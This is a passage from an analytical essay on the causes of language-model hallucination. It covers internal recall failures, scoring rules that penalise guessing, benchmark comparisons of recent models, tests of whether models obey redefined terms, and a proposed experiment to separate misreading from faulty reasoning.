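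A first token can give the answer away. Someone who learns that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may guess Paris without knowing it. To check for this, the researchers took errors where the correct first token was not among the model's likely choices. They compared the correct token with a wrong one of the same type, such as the beginning of another city's name, to which the model gave a similar probability. The four models tested were more confident continuing from the correct token 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The models therefore have some knowledge of these answers, but the margin is small enough that many of the corrections could be good guesses.

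| Study | Models | What counts as having the answer available | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Three with 6 to 7 billion parameters | It is in the top 1% of tokens at some layer | 33% to 78% |
| Ruscio and Thompson | Eight with 1 to 8 billion | It outscores similar answers inside the model | 23% to 43% |
| Sok and colleagues | Sixteen with 0.27 to 72 billion | The model can finish it from the first token | About 20% to 50% |
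| Calderon and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | The model can supply it in its original passage | More than 70% |

The last row comes closest to measuring a current leading model, and Calderon and colleagues report that the share was even higher in stronger models. But a failure to recall a stored fact can still begin early. If a model connects the Boardwalk club with Oasis only when it starts from "Oasis", it fails during enrichment when a question starts from the club, even though the fact is in its parameters. The 70% therefore includes an unknown number of early failures.

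Sok and colleagues' figures also complicate the idea that late errors take over as models grow. In their data, the share of errors that a first token could correct stayed roughly level across model sizes. The study discussed earlier found that larger models had a higher share of commitment failures, in which the model gives the right answer substantial probability but chooses another.

### What follows if both kinds exist

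Larger models store more facts, so they should make fewer errors that come from retrieving nothing useful about a name, but they may still lose an answer they have retrieved. Both early and late errors in a direct answer happen "before reasoning" if the phrase means before the written trace, but only the early errors do if it means in the early layers.

Early errors may also be more stable than late ones. When Yu and colleagues added noise to the numbers representing the subject, 86% of the noise samples failed to correct an enrichment (early) error, compared with 45% for an extraction (late) error. If unstable early representations caused most inconsistency, we would expect the opposite. However, adding noise is not the same as rewording a prompt, and it can't supply a fact the model lacks. The uncertainty data don't resolve the question either, because the paper's text describes models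 as less certain when they make enrichment errors, but its figures show slightly more uncertainty for extraction errors (4.76 against 4.54).

A model's inconsistent answers about the same fact seem to come from different internal processes. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) asked for the same facts in simple questions and in longer queries that requested several facts. Models relied on more similar internal components when their answers agreed, and measures of this similarity predicted with 78% accuracy whether the answers would agree. This is evidence that context changes how a model retrieves a fact, but it doesn't show that the change starts at an early layer.

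It is uncertain how much of this applies to the largest models. Ferrando and colleagues' steering had weaker effects in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 than in the 2-billion-parameter version. Ruscio and Thompson tested five more models, from the Qwen3 family, and their adjustment restored the first token in 47% of errors at 0.6 billion parameters and 85% at 14 billion. Percentages from small models may therefore not hold in much larger ones. The mechanisms themselves are more likely to carry over, as the familiar-name circuit did from Gemma to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

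Most of the internal studies also examined short answers given without a reasoning trace. A trace can help a model recall facts it missed at first. Calderon and colleagues found that in models trained to reason, traces recovered 40% to 65% of the facts the models had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not stored.

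## What reduces the failures when model size is held fixed?

Developers can change a model's answers without adding parameters by changing what post-training rewards, spelling out what a question means, or supplying the facts. If one of these changes removes an error, that is some evidence of the cause. But a search tool can help both a model that never learned a fact and one that learned it but couldn't recall it, so its success doesn't show which was the problem. So far, penalising guesses and supplying facts have the best results. Spelling out what a question means matters most to the upstream account, but it has been tested least well.

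### When does a guess pay?

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, subtracts k points for a wrong one and gives nothing for abstaining. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right will score, on average,

p − k × (1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than k / (1 + k).

| Cost of a wrong answer (k) | Confidence above which answering pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
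| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Most tests use the scoring in the first row, so a model gains by guessing a stranger's birthday even though it will be right only about once in 365 tries. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to penalise confident errors and give partial credit for admitting uncertainty. Partial credit works much like a penalty. If a wrong answer scores zero and abstaining scores a quarter of a point, a model should answer only when p is above 25%, the same threshold as in the second row. They argue that adding a few such tests would achieve little while hundreds of others still reward guessing.

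Training can also reward a model for saying how confident it is. One way is to borrow a rule that meteorologists use to score forecasts. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and earns 1 point if it is right, minus the squared distance between q and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Its average reward is then

p − p × (1 − q)² − (1 − p) × q²

which is highest when q equals p. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if it reports 30%, and loses 0.27 if it claims 90%. Under this rule it still pays to name somebody, so the model might answer "Murakami, but I'm only 5% sure". That is false but hardly confident, and the user can decide whether to rely on it.

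Neither rule identifies which of a model's answers are doubtful. A model that couldn't distinguish these from its other answers would have the same confidence in all of them, and would have to answer every question or none. These rewards can therefore reduce hallucination only as far as the model can already distinguish reliable answers from doubtful ones, or can learn to do so in training.

### What o4-mini gained by guessing

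OpenAI's comparison of o4-mini with the newer, small reasoning version of GPT-5 on SimpleQA gives an idea of how much a model's sense of what it knows can reduce errors. o4-mini attempted an additional 51% of the questions. Its rate of correct answers was 2 percentage points higher, and its rate of wrong answers was 49 points higher. If the two models know roughly the same facts, only about one in 25 of o4-mini's extra guesses was right.

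o4-mini ranks higher on a test that counts only right answers, where it scores 2 more points than the newer model. But it also makes 49 more errors, so a penalty of about 0.04 points (2/49) per wrong answer would make the two models tie. Subtracting even a twentieth of a point per wrong answer would put the newer model ahead.

OpenAI has not published the size of either model, and it changed much more than one reward between them, so this comparison is not the controlled test that Yu and colleagues' survey found missing. It does show that the share of wrong answers can fall by about two thirds without a rise in the share of correct answers.

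A model may not need to be large to abstain well. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori, where a small model with no ability in the language can simply abstain, while one with some ability has to estimate whether it can answer correctly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that when AA-Omniscience was new, the 9-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano 9B V2 had a higher net score on it than much larger models. Artificial Analysis told the outlet that accuracy on the test correlates strongly with model size, but the hallucination rate does not.

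### From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4

Google's recent models show the largest documented drop in guessing. The table uses AA-Omniscience's original questions. The wrong-answer shares and the last column are calculated from the published figures. The last column shows what the score would be if each wrong answer deducted 3 points instead of 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share | Score at k = 3 |
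|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56% | 88% | about 39% | about −60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 50% | about 22% | about −12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 15% | about 8% | about 27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 51% | about 19% | about 6 |

The most useful comparison for separating size from other causes is between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis measured almost the same accuracy for both, but The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the hallucination rate fell by 38 points. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the newer model as based on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* for the architecture and training data. The older card describes a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

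So the two models probably have the same size and pre-training, and post-training probably explains most of the change. But the newer card gives no parameter count and doesn't describe how Google reduced guessing. It also reports that 3.1 Pro reasons considerably better than its predecessor, which could have helped the model detect doubtful answers. We therefore can't attribute the fall to rewards alone.

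If Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer questions that Gemini 3 Pro had got wrong, it must have had some signal that its answers were doubtful. A model that misreads a question and confidently answers a different one has no such signal. Those errors would therefore look more like guesses than undetected misreadings, although an uncertain interpretation of the question could also produce that signal.

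Gemini 4 is harder to interpret because both its size and its training data may have changed. Google said in July 2026 that it had begun its most ambitious pre-training so far for the new generation, as 李丹 (2026) reported in *谷歌AI突然“开火”*. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the first of the new models gave about 5 fewer right answers and 15 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro. That is an improvement if a wrong answer does more than a third as much harm as a right one does good.

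Astra gave 13 more right answers per 100 questions than Argon, but also about 11 more wrong ones. The benchmark's one-point penalty for wrong answers happens to balance these differences, so the net scores were nearly equal, at 42 for Argon and 43 for GPT-6 Astra. A pharmacist would presumably prefer Argon because it makes fewer errors, though a student looking for leads might prefer Astra.

On the revised questions, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports an accuracy of 48% and a hallucination rate of 4% for Argon, which means it got about 2% of the questions wrong. Carbon, the stronger version, had an accuracy of 58% and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it got 4% to 5% wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 had a hallucination rate of 50% and a net score of 48, which imply that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. It answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but its net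 score was 6 points lower.

Those figures are for Carbon at its high reasoning setting. At the medium setting, Artificial Analysis lists a hallucination rate of 4%. The parameters are presumably the same at both settings, so more reasoning seems to have made Carbon more likely either to guess or to treat its own guesses as correct.

### Do models keep to a definition?

The strict upstream account predicts that many errors will disappear if the user specifies in advance what the question means. This only works if the model uses that meaning. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do so with 30 short problems in logic and circuit design, some of which gave familiar symbols a new meaning.

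In ordinary Boolean algebra, AB means "A and B", A + B means "A or B", and A′ means "not A". In one test, models had to simplify AB + A′B after a prompt redefined AB to mean A + B. Under the new definition, the expression becomes A + B + A′ + B, which is always true because either A or A′ must be true. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both answered B, which is correct under the usual definition. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the new definition.

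Haiku failed on a different prompt, which defined a NAND gate as one that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. (A real NAND gate outputs 1 except when both inputs are 1.) It rejected the prompt's definition and used the standard one. This is hard to call a misreading, because the model had evidently noticed the definition. The researchers count it as an error only if the model was supposed to obey the prompt.

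They call a return to the usual meaning "semantic override" and describe it as the most prevalent kind of failure, but it occurred in only four of 90 responses. Haiku and GPT-5.2 Pro each made three errors, including one override, and Gemini 3 Pro made six, including two overrides. For Gemini, unstated assumptions were just as common. Three of the other four errors by Haiku and GPT-5.2 Pro have no category in the published breakdown.

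These failures also fit only half of the upstream account, which attributes failures to meanings that are wrong or unstable. A return to the usual sense is wrong but stable. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro gave the same wrong answer, and would probably give it again, since the usual meaning would still lead to it. Thota and colleagues point out that detectors which look for disagreement among a model's answers work less well on such errors. Semantic override can therefore help explain hallucinations that a model repeats, but not why a model would answer "Fosse" one day and "Murakami" the next.

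The test also doesn't measure how much an ordinary clarification helps. It uses definitions that conflict with strong habits, and doesn't compare each problem with a version that leaves the term vague. A company that tells an AI agent to count as customers only people who have signed a contract and paid is asking for a much smaller departure from habit. Even with the conflicting definitions, the models got 86%, 86% and 71% of the redefinition problems right.

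### Familiar associations against the question

A larger test from July 2026 uses questions whose wording implies one answer while familiar associations suggest another. For example, someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which would leave the car at home. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute such answers to how often patterns appear in the training text, where short distances usually go with walking.

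They express this as a ratio. If the misleading association is more common in training than the correct one, then

P(misleading answer) / P(correct answer) ≳ (frequency of misleading pattern / frequency of correct pattern) × c

where c compares how strongly each pattern leads to its answer, and they assume it is at least 1. If the walking pattern is four times as common, the model will favour walking by at least about 4 to 1.

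The derivation assumes most of what it sets out to explain. It supposes that once the question has activated both patterns, nothing else in the wording changes the balance between them. Context could never correct such a model. The researchers accept that real prompts shift the balance, and treat their theorem as a description of the cases where the shift is too small.

Their main experiment is more informative and uses 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a short biography that fits both scientists, adds one fact that rules out one of them, and asks which scientist is being described. For example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. The models had no search tools. The researchers also asked about the two relevant facts separately, to see whether the model knew them, and repeated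 the main question with both scientists' profiles in the prompt.

| Model and reasoning setting | Errors with names only | Errors when it knew both facts | Errors with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 2.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 7.9% | 0% |
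| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.2% | 2.6% | 0% |

Choosing at random would give 50% errors. Gemini helped to write the questions, so its low figures may flatter it.

Claude at its low setting answered both separate questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, but chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. These mistakes made up 61% of all its errors. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky, but missing facts can't easily explain most of its mistakes. The model had the facts but failed to use them when asked a slightly different question.

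This is good evidence for a failure before the written reasoning, but the rest of the table limits what we can conclude from it. More reasoning cut Claude's error rate on facts it knew from 19.0% to 2.6%, and DeepSeek's from 34.5% to 6.0%, although the set of known facts differed somewhat between the two settings. If the strict upstream account were right, reasoning couldn't correct errors like these. However, GPT-5.2 improved only a little, and Gemini got slightly worse.

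The profiles removed nearly all the errors at every setting. Since the biography and the deciding fact stayed the same, the models must have been able to understand them. The errors without the profiles probably came from having to recall facts about two people at once.

Hu and colleagues then tested whether models simply prefer famous names, as a crude version of their theory would suggest. Instead, in all eight settings, models were wrong less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. GPT-5.2 at its high setting, for example, was wrong on 8.2% of those questions and 13.5% of the others. The researchers conclude that the misleading associations are more specific, such as the link between one person and one award. They couldn't measure how often these associations occur in the models' training data, so the role of frequency remains a reasonable guess.

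These errors also seem fairly consistent across repeated samples. On a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy scored 0.53 at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. A method that compared each answer with the full profiles scored 0.99.

A second set of 500 questions resembles the car wash example more closely. In one, a payroll department scans receipts, a toll agency needs the original for a refund, and the user asks what to give payroll. The right answer is a copy, but one model chose the original. The prompt contains everything needed to answer, so missing facts and poor recall shouldn't matter much. DeepSeek without reasoning got 36.4% of the 500 questions wrong, Claude 16.2%, GPT-5.2 8.8% and Gemini 3.6%.

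The upstream account is more plausible here, since the models seem to react to a familiar cue and overlook the detail that matters. But a model also has to infer that payroll might not return the receipt to answer correctly. If it read both sentences correctly but never drew that inference, its reasoning failed. Hu and colleagues observed only the answers and don't claim to have located the cause.

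### Writing down the problem first

Kumar and Rana try to settle the model's interpretation of a problem by having it describe the problem before solving it. They forbid any solution in the first prompt, and in the second they ask for a plan that uses only the description. For a medication schedule, the description might include a rule that two drugs must be taken at least four hours apart, and anyone could then check the plan against that rule.

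Kumar and Rana compared this prompting method with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step, and with ReAct, in which it alternates between reasoning and actions such as looking something up.

| Method | Broken constraints | Unstated assumptions | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Medium | Frequent | Low |
| ReAct | Medium to low | Occasional | Medium |
| Description first | Low | Rare | High |

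No counts support the researchers' own ratings, and a method that demands explicit structure will tend to look clearer to people who value such structure.

Even with better measurements, the comparison would not isolate the effect of interpretation, because the first prompt also makes the model write more before it answers, and extra text can help for other reasons. A fairer test would have a second group write equally long notes that don't define the problem. Kumar and Rana acknowledge that a mistake in the model's description carries over into the plan, so it would also help to replace that description with one written by a person. If the person's version worked much better, faulty interpretation would be a likely cause of the remaining errors. Hu and colleagues suggest a related method, in which the model identifies the deciding condition before answering, but they leave it for future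 work.

### Supplying the facts

Retrieval means searching for relevant documents and adding them to the prompt. It directly addresses missing facts but should help least when a model misunderstands the question, because the model may then search for the wrong thing.

Google's FACTS benchmark has separate tests for answering from memory, answering with a search tool, and keeping to a supplied document. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives scores on these tests for leading models of late 2025.

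| Model | From memory | With search | Keeping to a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |

The tests use different questions, so subtracting one column from another doesn't give the effect of search. The gap between models is more informative. When the models answer from memory, the best of the three scores 46 points higher than the worst, but with search the gap is only 11 points. We would expect the gap to narrow if models differ mainly in which facts they can recall, because search gives them all the same facts.

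In the last column, about a third of the responses failed even though the models had been given the material. The model with the best memory did no better than GPT-5. Fan and colleagues' models also misused real sources, even with web search, and retrieved text can be false.

The same limits appear in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that millions of people see above their search results. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) describes an analysis of 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, in which the summaries were accurate 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. Google objects that the answer key contains errors, that another AI model did the grading, and that people don't search for the kinds of things the test asks about. The first two objections mean that the true error rate could be lower, or higher if the grader was lenient. The third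 means that the measured rate may not apply to everyday searches.

Hu and colleagues' scientist test gives a cleaner measure, because the same models answered the same questions with and without profiles that supplied the facts. With neither profiles nor reasoning, DeepSeek got 37.2% of the questions wrong. Reasoning alone cut this to 10.6%, profiles alone to 3.4%, and the two together to zero. Since each method removed most of the errors by itself, many of the errors could be fixed by either one.

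### An experiment that would separate the accounts

Researchers could use the same layout to test the upstream account by supplying the interpretation instead of the facts. Each question would appear in four versions: with a correct interpretation, a correct chain of steps, both, or neither. Models of several sizes would answer all four.

The problem about John's savings, in which a model read four weeks as 40 days, illustrates the difference between the two kinds of help. A correct interpretation would state that he saves on 28 days and pays for the toy out of his savings. The correct steps would be to multiply the number of days by the daily amount and subtract the price, without giving the number of days. A model that is given only the steps and still reads four weeks as 40 days will still answer $108 instead of $72.

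R is the chance that the model ends up with the right interpretation, at once or after correcting itself, and s, as before, is the chance that its steps are right. With no help, the model should answer correctly R × s of the time. Supplying the interpretation raises R to 1, and supplying the steps raises s to 1. The numbers below are invented. In both accounts, s rises from 60% to 80% to 95% as the model grows. R stays at 80% in the strict upstream account, but rises from 80% to 95% to 99% in the capability account.

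| Account | Parameters | Neither | Interpretation only | Steps only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict upstream | 1 billion | 48% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Strict upstream | 10 billion | 64% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Strict upstream | 100 billion | 76% | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| Capability | 1 billion | 48% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Capability | 10 billion | 76% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Capability | 100 billion | 94% | 95% | 99% | 100% |

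At 1 billion parameters the two accounts predict the same results, so a study of one small model can't decide between them. At 100 billion, the strict upstream account predicts that supplying the interpretation adds 19 points, while the capability account predicts 1 point. A thousand questions per version would be more than enough to tell these two gains apart. The moderate upstream account predicts a gain between them.

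R is the "neither" column divided by the "interpretation only" column, and it is a better guide than the gain in points. For the largest model, R is 76/95 (80%) in one account and 94/95 (99%) in the other.

In practice, a model that lacked a necessary fact for one question in ten would reach only about 90% even with both kinds of help. The researchers could use problems that contain every necessary fact, as John's does, or treat the shortfall as an estimate of errors that neither account explains. They would also have to count abstentions separately from wrong answers and tell every model the same penalty for a wrong answer. Otherwise, if larger models were more cautious, they could appear to misread more questions.

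A fifth version, with a wrong interpretation, would measure how often a model detects and corrects the error. The experiment could also test inconsistency by asking each question in ten wordings. If rewording a question changes the answer because it changes the model's interpretation, adding the same correct interpretation to all ten wordings should produce the same answer each time, even if that answer is wrong. The models should come from one family with the same training data and post-training, which rules out comparisons like the one between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4.
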